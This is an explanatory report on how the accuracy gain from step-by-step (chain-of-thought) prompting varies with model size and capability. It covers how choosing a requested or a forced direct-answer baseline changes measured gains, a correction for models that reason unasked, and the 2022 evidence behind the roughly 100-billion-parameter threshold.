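# How the gain from step-by-step prompting depends on model scale, and how to forecast threshold effects

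## What step-by-step prompting is and how its gain is counted

Step-by-step prompting, usually called chain-of-thought prompting, is a way of asking a language model a question so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and a prompt is the text it starts from. The technique changes only the prompt, not the model. It spread in 2022, when it raised the largest models' scores on arithmetic and logic questions but left the scores of most small models unchanged or lower.

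Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrated step-by-step prompting with a school problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? When the model answered directly, with no written reasoning first, it gave 27. With step-by-step prompting, it first wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and then correctly answered 9. To answer directly, the model has to do both operations before it produces its first digit. When it writes out the steps, it can start the second operation from the 3 already in the text. Harder problems can take more steps, and so get more computation.

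### Worked examples and bare instructions

There are two common ways to get a model to do this. Wei and colleagues used worked examples. They put eight questions before the real one, each followed by a few sentences of reasoning and then the answer, and the model continued in the same way. Their comparison prompt kept the example questions and answers but left out the reasoning. Prompting with examples is called few-shot prompting, and it requires someone to write examples that suit the task. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that accuracy fell when the example questions were of a different type from the test questions.

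Kojima and colleagues used "zero-shot" prompts, meaning prompts without examples. They wrote "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. A second prompt repeated the question and the model's reasoning and added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that a program could pick out the final number. They used the same "Let's think step by step" instruction for arithmetic, puzzles about shuffled objects and questions about dates.

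### Benchmarks and the gain

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a model's accuracy is the share of them it gets right. Five benchmarks recur in work on step-by-step prompting:

- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced it.
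- MATH, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, holds 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Many evaluators use a 500-problem subset, MATH-500.
- BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks of logic, language and common sense on which, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), no earlier model had beaten the average human rater.
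- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions with four options in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. It comes from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*.
- GPQA Diamond is the hardest 198 of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. On the full 448, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports, experts with or near a PhD in the field scored 65%, and skilled outsiders with web access 34%.

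The gain from step-by-step prompting is a model's accuracy with it minus the same model's accuracy when it answers directly, in percentage points. Kojima and colleagues' results for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 illustrate this calculation. CommonsenseQA, in the last row, is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Benchmark and form of prompt | Direct answer (%) | Step by step (%) | Gain (points) |
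| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, bare instruction | 10.4 | 40.7 | 30.3 |
| GSM8K, eight examples | 15.6 | 48.7 | 33.1 |
| CommonsenseQA, bare instruction | 68.8 | 64.6 | −4.2 |

Each row compares two prompts that either both include examples or both omit them. Subtracting 10.4% from 48.7% would give a gain of 38.3 points, but about five of those points come from including examples at all, with or without reasoning. The last row shows that the gain can be negative even in a large model.

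Evaluators need to elicit the direct answer as carefully as the reasoned one. They can ask the model for the answer alone (the requested baseline) or start the model's reply and stop it a few words later (the forced baseline). Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that this choice can change the gain by many points.

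### Size, compute and capability

Claims about which models gain from step-by-step prompting usually involve ranking the models on one of several scales. Model size is the number of a model's parameters, which are the values set during training. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM has 540 billion. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, about 3 × 10²³ for that version of GPT-3. It grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text.

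Within one family of models, size and compute tend to rise together, so a graph against either has much the same shape. This doesn't always hold across families. As Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher, another DeepMind model, but took similar compute to train. The parameter count is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to produce each token. The largest Mistral model that Ariel and colleagues tested has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time.

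Capability is a model's general level of performance, estimated from many benchmarks. One such estimate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Larger models usually have higher capability, but a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one for two main reasons.

One is the training data. In *TinyGSM* (2023), a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 44.6% to 68.2% on GSM8K after extra training on synthetic school problems with solutions written as short programs. The model that scored 40.7% in the table was probably more than a hundred times larger. The other is what developers do after the main round of training. In the MMLU paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, an 11-billion-parameter model called UnifiedQA, which had further training on question answering, scored 48.9%, against 43.9% for GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

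Later training can also change how much a model benefits from written reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K problems with full solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained it to output only the final answer, it solved 5.2%. This difference comes from training rather than prompting, so it isn't a gain in the sense defined above. But it shows that a fairly small model could make good use of written steps in 2021, a year before prompting studies found that models of about that size did not benefit from them.

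The threshold is the size or capability at which the gain turns from zero or negative to positive. In 2022 the usual estimate was around 100 billion parameters. Wei, Tay and colleagues cautioned that better data could lower such a threshold, so it is not a fixed property of the ability. A threshold in parameters is best read as describing how developers built models at the time.

### Built-in reasoning

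In the 2022 experiments, whether a model reasoned in writing depended on the prompt. Developers have since trained models to do so without being prompted, which this report calls built-in reasoning. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide describes its reasoning models as generating an internal chain of thought to analyze the prompt. The news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI advised users to leave "think step by step" out of their prompts for these models because they were already trained to reason that way.

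Models now commonly reason step by step without being asked. Ariel and colleagues report that three leading developers now sell flagship models that reason by default, and that users can no longer turn the reasoning off. Models with no reasoning mode, or with the mode turned off, often reason step by step too. When they told 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to show no working, the models still gave long answers about a third of the time, though not every long answer contained reasoning.

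In 2022 the question was whether asking for reasoning helps, and from what model size. If a model reasons without being asked, adding the instruction may change very little. A gain near zero could then mean either that written reasoning does not help on the task or that the model reasoned both with and without the instruction. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs a way to remove the reasoning. The comparison then measures how much written reasoning adds, regardless of what prompted it.

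### Floors, ceilings and curves

Accuracy in percent can be slightly misleading because it is bounded at both ends. The floor is the lowest score a benchmark can show in practice. On MMLU, guessing among four options gives 25%, and GPT-3 models of up to 13 billion parameters scored about that. On GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number, the floor is close to zero. BIG-Bench Hard lies in between, and 8 of its 23 tasks have only two possible answers (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*). Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, so a model that ignores the format can score below the guessing rate.

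A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a model can reach in practice, and faulty questions keep it below 100%. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of GSM8K problems contain serious errors, which would put its ceiling above 98%.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close together to be told apart, as they now do on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, and the top three scores on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* leaderboard are now 96.3%, 96.1% and 95.3%. The benchmark has 198 questions, each worth about half a percentage point, so the gap between the top two scores is smaller than one question. Vals AI, an evaluation company, no longer runs the test on new models (*GPQA Diamond*).

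Log-odds are a way of stretching the two ends of the scale. For a share p of right answers,

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 80% has log-odds of ln 4, about 1.39. Suppose a method triples a model's odds of a right answer, which always adds about 1.10 to the log-odds. A model that scored 50% would then score 75%, a gain of 25 points. A model that scored 94% would score about 98%, and one that scored 2% would score about 6%, so the same improvement in odds adds only about 4 points near either end of the scale.

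A sigmoid is the S-shaped curve that results when a score climbs from floor to ceiling, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Its usual form is

score = f + (c − f) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))),

where f is the floor, c the ceiling, x the measure of scale or capability, m the midpoint and k the steepness. Take a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and k = 1. At the midpoint the score is 62.5%, and one more unit of x adds about 17 points. Four units below the midpoint the score is 26.3%, and one more unit adds about 2, which on a test of a few hundred questions is hard to distinguish from luck. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of the score are simply k(x − m), a straight line, and straight lines are much easier to extend.

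The time horizon measures performance as a length of time instead of a percentage. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. Evaluators give the model many tasks of known length, fit a sigmoid to its successes and failures, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, maintained by the evaluation group METR, lists a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a 2025 model, on tasks drawn mostly from software work. The scale has no built-in maximum, but METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

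### The forecaster's problem

A method that gives no gain, or does harm, on every available model may still help the next one, so a forecast based on those results can be wrong. Step-by-step prompting is the standard example. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected several others, including further-training methods that harmed small models but helped large ones.

A 2021 forecast for the MATH benchmark turned out to be far off. When Hendrycks and colleagues published the benchmark that year, no model they tested scored above 6.9%, and having models write out a solution before answering made them less accurate. Assuming that accuracy rises by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in size, they calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. They did not expect anyone to build one, and concluded that the field needed new algorithms. By 2026, Ariel and colleagues' open-weight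 models, none larger than 35 billion parameters, averaged 46.9% with step-by-step prompting on the MATH-500 questions that drew long replies even when only the answer was requested. When forced to answer the same questions directly, they averaged 17.7%. The forecast failed partly because models of a given size improved, and partly because writing out a solution first, which had lowered accuracy in 2021, now raised it by 29 points.

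Near the ceiling, by contrast, the gain in points can understate how much a method helps. If a method adds 20 points to one model and 2 points to its successor, it may have stopped mattering, or the successor may already have scored 96% without it, leaving at most 4 points to gain. Going from 96% to 98% halves the number of errors. The same method might still add 20 points on a harder benchmark, but scores on the saturated one can't show whether it would.

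## Choosing the direct answer against which the gain is measured

The gain is the accuracy of step-by-step answers minus the accuracy of direct answers, so it depends equally on both. If a model is asked for only the answer but writes out its reasoning anyway, the baseline already includes some of the benefit of that reasoning, and the measured gain is too small.

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched off the built-in reasoning of three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and gave them GSM8K problems under two instructions: "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning" and "Think step by step".

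| Model | Replies with a bare answer when asked for one (%) | Accuracy, answer alone requested (%) | Accuracy, step by step (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 90.0 | 90.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2 | 44.4 | 94.2 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5 | 96.2 | 95.6 | −0.6 |

On these figures, step-by-step prompting adds 50 points to the 32-billion-parameter model and about zero to the smaller and larger ones. But only Qwen3-32B usually gave a bare answer. The other two almost always wrote more than the answer under both instructions, so the comparison for them was largely between two sets of replies that both contained reasoning. Lei and colleagues also began each model's reply with words that led straight into the answer, and scored the first answer it gave. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH together was then 18.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 33.6% for the 32-billion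 and 40.7% for the 235-billion.

### Models that reason when told not to

How often this happens depends heavily on the form of the answer. Lei and colleagues tested six models on six benchmarks and had another language model judge whether each reply contained a step of inference before the answer. With built-in reasoning off (or, for one model, at its minimum), such a step appeared in 5% of replies to yes/no questions, 46% of replies to multiple-choice questions, and nearly all replies to questions where the model had to produce the answer itself. The strict instruction lowered these shares to 0.1%, 5% and 62%. So the problem is worst on benchmarks like GSM8K and MATH, where researchers often look for gains from written reasoning.

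This happens partly because developers often train a single model for two modes, on a mixture of answers with and without long reasoning, and habits from one mode carry over into the other. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on different data. On MATH-500 with reasoning off, the copy trained on the mixture wrote an average of 2,971 tokens per answer and scored 77.4%. A copy trained only on answers without long reasoning wrote an average of 430 tokens and scored 53.1%.

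They also had a judge model read replies from three of Alibaba's own Qwen3 models with reasoning off, and it found reasoning in 92 to 100% of those replies. The one prompt they print asks the model to reason step by step, so this is more a test of the off switch than of a request for a bare answer. A different training recipe roughly halved the length of replies with reasoning off, without lowering accuracy. How much a model reasons unasked therefore depends partly on the developer's training choices, and it could go up or down in the next generation.

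Published comparisons rarely guard against any of this. Ariel and colleagues collected 25 published claims about which models benefit most from some prompting or inference method, and 20 of them use a direct-answer baseline. In six of the 20, the researchers asked for the answer alone. In another six they posed the question and did not restrict the reply, and in four they showed example questions with answers but no reasoning. They constrained the reply itself in only four studies, for example with the cue "The answer is", which Kojima and colleagues used in 2022.

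Examples with bare answers may prevent unrequested reasoning nearly as well. When Ariel and colleagues put five of them before each GSM8K question, the share of long replies fell from 44% to 4%. Wei and colleagues used this kind of baseline in their 2022 experiments, so unrequested reasoning probably distorted their gains less than it distorts gains measured today with a plain request.

### The same models under two baselines

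Ariel and colleagues measured how much the choice of baseline matters. Their main panel was 29 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, none larger than 35 billion parameters. The models answered all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, the 398 MATH-500 questions with numeric answers, and questions from 25 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks. Exclusion rules removed one model from the BIG-Bench Hard results. The team held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, until they had finished the other analyses. Its questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages.

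Every model answered every question in three ways, with any built-in reasoning mode off:

- With step-by-step prompting, the prompt included "Let's think step by step".
- For the requested baseline, it asked for the final answer without any working.
- For the forced baseline, the evaluators kept that request but also wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply, and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens (64 on HotpotQA, where some answers are long names).

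They repeated all this under 24 prompt templates, drawn at random from a bank of prompts that differed in wording, separators and other surface features. They drew another 24 to test decisions made from the first set.

They tracked unrequested reasoning with w, the share of a model's requested answers that are long, meaning over 16 tokens, the limit of the forced baseline. On GSM8K, w averaged 43% and ranged from 0% to 100% across models. A judge model checked 2,525 of the requested answers and found a real step toward the solution in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short ones. So w is an upper bound on how often a model reasons, and the true average on GSM8K was probably around 27%.

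The effect was large even in the most accurate model tested on mathematics, Alibaba's commercial Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off. When asked for only the answers to the 398 MATH-500 questions, it gave long responses 79% of the time. Its gain from step-by-step prompting was 2.7 points against the requested baseline (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) and 16.0 points against the forced baseline (12.5 to 19.5). An evaluator who saw only the 2.7-point gain would reasonably conclude that this model hardly needs written reasoning for competition mathematics.

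The degree to which models reason unasked, w, varies widely. If it were the same for every model, the requested baseline would shrink all gains by a similar proportion and mostly preserve their order. For every pair of models, Ariel and colleagues checked which one gained more under each baseline.

| Result for the panel | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average w (%) | 43 | 43 | 32 |
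| Pairs of models that changed order (%) | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| Model series in which the gain rose with size, requested baseline | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Model series in which the gain rose with size, forced baseline | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Slope of gain on baseline accuracy, requested baseline | −0.32 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Slope of gain on baseline accuracy, forced baseline | 0.34 | 1.07 | 0.82 |

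About one pair of models in five changed order, whereas changing the template alone reordered 4 to 8% of pairs. Some of these reversals hardly matter because the two models have nearly equal gains. But on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines still changed order.

The rows on model series concern the 2022 claim that larger models gain more from step-by-step prompting. A series is a set of models of at least two sizes from the same family and generation. On MATH-500, the claim held in nearly every series under the requested baseline but in only half under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held slightly more often under the forced baseline. Eight short series are too few to settle the claim, but a researcher could have reported quite different conclusions from the same models depending on the baseline.

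The slopes matter more for forecasting. Ariel and colleagues fitted a line across models relating the gain to accuracy under the same baseline. They measured the two with different templates, so that a lucky baseline score could not also lower the gain. Under the forced baseline, a model with 10 points higher accuracy on MATH-500 gained about 11 points more from step-by-step prompting. Under the requested baseline, the difference was 0.3 points, so the gain looked unrelated to how good the model was.

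Part of this flattening comes from plotting gains against requested accuracy, because a model that reasons unasked gets both a higher requested accuracy and a smaller gain. Plotting gains against an outside measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, is a fairer test. Gains rose with the index under both baselines, again less steeply under the requested one, but the difference in slope was distinguishable from chance only on BIG-Bench Hard. The direction is consistent across the benchmarks, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

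Six larger models, with 8.9 to 675 billion parameters, went through the same procedure. With lenient scoring of format, the models changed order in 9 of 45 comparisons on the three main benchmarks, close to the panel's rate, though only 3 of the 28 comparisons with gaps above 5 points reversed. Unrequested reasoning did not follow size, so a forecaster can't assume that w will rise or fall as models grow. On GSM8K, w was 41% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, 27% for a related model with 8 billion, and about 0% for the largest Mistral model.

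These results come from four English benchmarks, one answer format and a few developers. When Ariel and colleagues resampled whole model families instead of single models, the interval for the share of reversed pairs on GSM8K was 10% to 39%. The "one in five" figure is an average over these models, and another set could give half or double that.

### Correcting for unrequested reasoning

The count w gives a rough way to convert one gain into the other. Write C for accuracy with step-by-step prompting, F for forced accuracy and R for requested accuracy. Suppose long requested answers are right as often as step-by-step answers, and short ones are right as often as forced answers. Then

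R = wC + (1 − w)F,

and the gain over the requested baseline is

C − R = C − wC − (1 − w)F = (1 − w)(C − F).

If a model answers at length in a share w of cases, only a share 1 − w of its forced-baseline gain remains. Ariel and colleagues call what remains the corrected gain. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, w is 0.79 and the forced-baseline gain (C − F) is 16.0 points, so the corrected gain is 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. The measured gain over the requested baseline was 2.7 points. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 100 questions, w was 0.39 and the forced-baseline gain was 16.2 points, so the corrected gain was 0.61 × 16.2, or about 9.9 points. The measured gain was 8.0 points.

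The formula also shows how a trend can mislead. If three successive models each gained 40 points over the forced baseline, with w at 0, 0.4 and 0.8, their gains over the requested baseline would be 40, 24 and 8 points. Someone extrapolating from those three gains would predict that step-by-step reasoning is about to stop helping, although it still adds 40 points over the forced baseline.

A rewording experiment supports the mechanism. Ariel and colleagues reran both mathematics benchmarks with four versions of the sentence that asks for the final answer, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The wording changed how often a given model reasoned. In every model whose w changed by at least 0.2 (13 on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500), requested accuracy rose with w, while forced accuracy stayed flat. Because each model was compared with itself, differences in ability between models cannot explain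 this.

The two assumptions hold only loosely. On MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, about 70% of the way from forced to step-by-step accuracy on the same questions. Short requested answers scored a few points below forced ones. A third, unstated assumption is that the questions a model answers at length are typical, but they are harder than average. On both mathematics benchmarks, each 10 points of difficulty raised the odds of a long answer by about 11%. If written reasoning helps most on those harder questions, the remaining gain on questions the model answers briefly is smaller than the formula predicts.

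The correction worked well for ranking models on MATH-500. The forced-baseline gain ordered 84 of 406 model pairs differently from the requested-baseline gain, while the corrected gain ordered only 24 differently. On GSM8K, the correction reduced the number of such pairs from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when the scoring accepted right answers in the wrong format.

The correction failed on HotpotQA, where the baselines reordered 84 pairs of models and the corrected gain left 88 out of order. Step-by-step prompting hardly helped on this benchmark (the median gain was 0.7 points), so tiny differences could swap two models. Length was also a poor sign of reasoning, since many answers are long names. Only 20% of the answers above 16 tokens contained a reasoning step, and raising the cutoff to 64 tokens caught just 13% of those that did. Before applying the correction to a new benchmark,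 an evaluator should read a sample of long answers and check that most contain reasoning.

### What starting the reply does to a model

The forced baseline removes most written reasoning, but it also makes the model continue a reply it did not begin, which some models do badly. In the experiments by Lei and colleagues, starting the reply for the model lowered average accuracy on yes/no questions from 84% to 75%, even though models seldom reason on such questions anyway. Almost all of the fall came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In about 28% of its yes/no replies, the answer box was empty, unclosed or unreadable, and the scoring counted these replies as wrong. In one of them, the model left the box empty and then correctly wrote that the answer was no, because Hawaii is a state and not a territory.

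On questions without answer options, the average fell from 84% to 33%. Most of the drop presumably comes from losing the written reasoning that nearly every reply had contained before. But some of it is due to the format, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Forcing can also raise accuracy. Ariel and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked for the answer and 50.7% when they started its reply for it, a difference they do not explain. When asked for the answer, the model wrote long replies to only 4% of the questions. Excluding this model lowered the share of reversed pairs only slightly, to 18% on both mathematics benchmarks, so the main result does not depend on it. For any particular model, a gain of 40 points over the forced baseline could still be a few points too high or too low.

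A model forced to answer directly can still do some reasoning. One model in the study by Lei and colleagues wrote "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160" inside the answer box. Others answered, explained their answer and then changed it. On questions without answer options, about 17% of forced replies contained a later answer that differed from the first. Those models could continue for thousands of tokens. A limit of 16 tokens prevents most such changes but still leaves room for a short sum.

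### Which baseline answers which question

A team that will run a model with a request for short answers should measure its gain against that same request. Any reasoning the model does unasked will also happen in use, so it belongs in the baseline. Measuring against the forced baseline, despite its side effects, gives a closer estimate of how much written reasoning contributes to a model's accuracy, or at what capability it starts to contribute. Most of the forecasting questions in this report concern one of these two quantities.

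The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about methods other than step-by-step prompting. Ariel and colleagues measured how five examples with bare answers affect accuracy on GSM8K. The examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points within the requested baseline and raised it by 2.9 points within the forced baseline. The likely reason is that the examples nearly stopped models from reasoning unasked, which lowered accuracy only where models had been free to reason.

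The forced baseline is no longer available for some leading models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* page, built-in reasoning is off by default in Claude Opus 4.8 and users can disable it in Claude Sonnet 5, but requests to disable it fail in Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 also returns an error if a user tries to write the start of its reply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. In Anthropic's tests at medium effort and above, a prompt line such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop it from reasoning. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 still had an effort setting of "none", which the company's *Reasoning models* guide recommends for tasks that do not benefit from reasoning.

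Some open-weight models also always reason before answering. Tinfoil, a hosting company, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 among them. Anyone who runs the weights directly can still write the start of the reply to skip the reasoning, though a model trained always to reason first may then behave oddly. For a closed model like Fable 5.2, an evaluator can change the effort setting to compare more reasoning with less, but has no clean way to measure the gain over no reasoning.

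### Setting up the measurement

The choice of baseline comes first, because ranking models by gains over one baseline and then running them with another can lead to a worse selection. Ariel and colleagues estimated the loss for a hypothetical team that can use step-by-step prompting on only a third of its models and picks the ones that gain most. If the team ranked models by forced-baseline gains but then ran them with a request for the answer, it lost 13.1 more points per chosen model on MATH-500 than if it had ranked them by requested-baseline gains. The added loss was 8.8 points on GSM8K and 3.0 on BIG-Bench Hard. With the opposite mismatch, the loss was 2.4 to 3.0 points.

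An evaluator who uses the requested baseline should choose the wording of the request as carefully as the baseline itself. Rewording that one sentence changed which of two models gained more in 13% of GSM8K pairs, compared with 1% under the forced baseline. When the model was given no instruction about showing its working, every GSM8K answer was long. Rewording the instruction to think step by step changed which model gained more in under 2% of pairs. An evaluator with time to test several phrasings should therefore test the request for the direct answer, and use the exact sentence that will appear in deployment if there is one.

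A few templates are usually enough, because results from a single template were already highly repeatable. Averaging over more templates does not correct for using the wrong baseline. By the study's estimate, the two baselines would agree on only about 81% of GSM8K pairs and 83% of MATH-500 pairs even with unlimited templates.

Badly formatted answers can distort a gain more than anything else in the procedure. Asked for a direct answer in a box, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B usually wrote the right kind of answer but left out the box. Strict scoring, which required the box, gave it 11.4% on GSM8K and a gain of 85.4 points. Lenient scoring, which accepted the bare answer, gave it 40.2% and a gain of 56.8 points. Formatting can distort the forced baseline too. On BIG-Bench Hard, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 19.8% under strict scoring and 65.8% under lenient scoring. Human raters agreed with 98.1% of the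 answers that lenient scoring accepted and strict scoring rejected, so lenient scoring is the better default for measuring reasoning. Strict scoring still makes sense if the software that receives the answers will reject a wrong format.

Replies that hit the length limit need to be counted separately. With built-in reasoning on, 42% of one Qwen model's GSM8K replies ran past a limit of 30,720 tokens and were marked wrong. Its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 96.3% with ordinary step-by-step prompting. Without the count of cut-off replies, this gap would look like evidence that built-in reasoning harms the model.

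When nobody knows yet how the models will run, Ariel and colleagues suggest a split pilot. Every model answers 100 questions step by step, and the evaluator collects direct answers to 50 of them by request and to the other 50 by forcing. The evaluator then estimates the gain by subtracting a mixture of the two baselines from the step-by-step score. This takes no more model calls than a pilot with one baseline, and it limited the loss under whichever deployment turned out worse. On GSM8K that loss was 1.8 points per chosen model, against 2.8 for the better of the two single-baseline pilots. The split pilot also had the smaller loss on the other three benchmarks, including HotpotQA. A team that already has forced-baseline gains can apply the correction instead, and on mathematics 50 questions were enough to estimate w.

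A paper that reports a gain should also state the exact request, the opening words and token limit of any forced reply, the number of templates, the scoring rule and the share of replies cut off. It should also give w for each model, which can be computed from answer lengths alone. Reporting the accuracies C, R and F, not just their differences, lets readers compute either gain. This matters most when fitting a curve across models from several studies, because gains measured against a request and gains measured against a forced answer do not belong on the same curve.

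## Finding the model size at which the gain begins

The rule that step-by-step prompting needs a model of about 100 billion parameters comes from the first experiments with the method, in 2022. Wei and colleagues compared prompts whose examples included the reasoning with prompts whose examples left it out. They tested three series of models, each in several sizes: PaLM, an earlier Google model called LaMDA, and GPT-3. They also tested two individual models, Google's UL2, with 20 billion parameters, and Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. These are some of their results on GSM8K.

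| Model | Parameters (billions) | Direct answer (%) | Step by step (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 | 20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 | 39.0 |
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 | 31.3 |

All seven models below 10 billion parameters did worse on GSM8K with step-by-step prompting, and UL2 scored about the same with it (4.4%) as without it (4.1%). The largest model of each series improved. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only from around 100 billion parameters, and that it hurts most models below 10 billion.

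### Different tasks, different thresholds

The 100 billion figure was only a rough summary even of these results. PaLM gained 20 points with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA gained 2.5 with slightly more. On other tasks, the gain began at much smaller model sizes. PaLM 8B rose from 55.1% to 75.2% at judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and LaMDA 8B rose from 1.5% to about 11% at joining the last letters of two names.

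Some of the largest models still lost accuracy with step-by-step prompting. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3 175B fell from 79.5% to 73.5% and Codex from 82.3% to 77.9%, while UL2, a much smaller model, rose from 34.2% to 51.4%. LaMDA 137B lost 4.9 points on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test. So the same model can be above the threshold for one task and below it for another, and on CommonsenseQA the gain did not rise steadily with size.

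Several of the changes in the smallest models probably have little to do with reasoning. StrategyQA asks yes/no questions, so guessing should get about half of them right. The smallest GPT-3 model scored 20.6% with direct answers and 0.9% step by step, so it seldom gave a readable answer. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often repeated themselves or never arrived at a final answer. The same problem can produce a false gain. GPT-3 1.3B went from 0.0% to 26.9% on the sports questions, which also have two possible answers, so both scores were below the guessing rate. PaLM 8B's gain on that task is better evidence because both scores were above that rate.

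A calculator also made a large difference. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, scored 10.1% on SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems, when it answered directly. Step-by-step prompting raised the score to 12.5%, a gain of about 2 points. When Wei and colleagues had a program recompute the equations in the written reasoning, the score rose to 28.3%, about 18 points above direct answers.

### What else differed between the small and large models

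The three series had few model sizes, with wide gaps between them. The PaLM series goes from 8B to 62B, and the GPT-3 series from 6.7B to 175B, a 26-fold increase.

A further problem with the GPT-3 series is that its last step changed both the size and the training. The three smaller models were text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, but the largest was text-davinci-002. Kojima and colleagues note that OpenAI further trained the "001" models on data collected up to October 2019, and text-davinci-002 on data up to June 2021. OpenAI later classed text-davinci-002 as a GPT-3.5 model. According to a comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, its further training used human-written demonstrations and model outputs that human raters had given the top score.

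Kojima and colleagues help separate the two because they also tested the original GPT-3 models, which had no such further training. They used MultiArith, a set of school arithmetic problems that take several operations.

| Model | Direct, no examples (%) | Bare instruction (%) | Direct, with examples (%) | Worked examples (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original GPT-3, 6.7B | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
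| Original GPT-3, 175B | 3.3 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 14.0 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 33.7 | 93.0 |

Within the original series, the gain from worked examples was 2.3 points at 6.7 billion parameters and 36.2 points at 175 billion, so different training does not explain the whole jump. But text-davinci-002 gained 59.3 points, so its training probably added a lot to the gain that Wei and colleagues recorded for their largest GPT-3 model.

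### Other early results by size

The threshold also depended on how researchers asked for the reasoning. With the bare instruction "Let's think step by step", PaLM's gains on GSM8K were 0.3 points at 8 billion parameters, 3.5 at 62 billion and 30.5 at 540 billion. With worked examples, PaLM 62B gained 20.3 points on the same benchmark. A researcher would therefore have placed PaLM's threshold for a sizeable gain well above 62 billion parameters after testing only the bare instruction, but below that size after testing only worked examples.

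Kojima and colleagues also gave the bare instruction to five models from other series, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. On MultiArith, the instruction changed their scores by between −1.7 and +0.4 points, and none scored above 4% with or without it.

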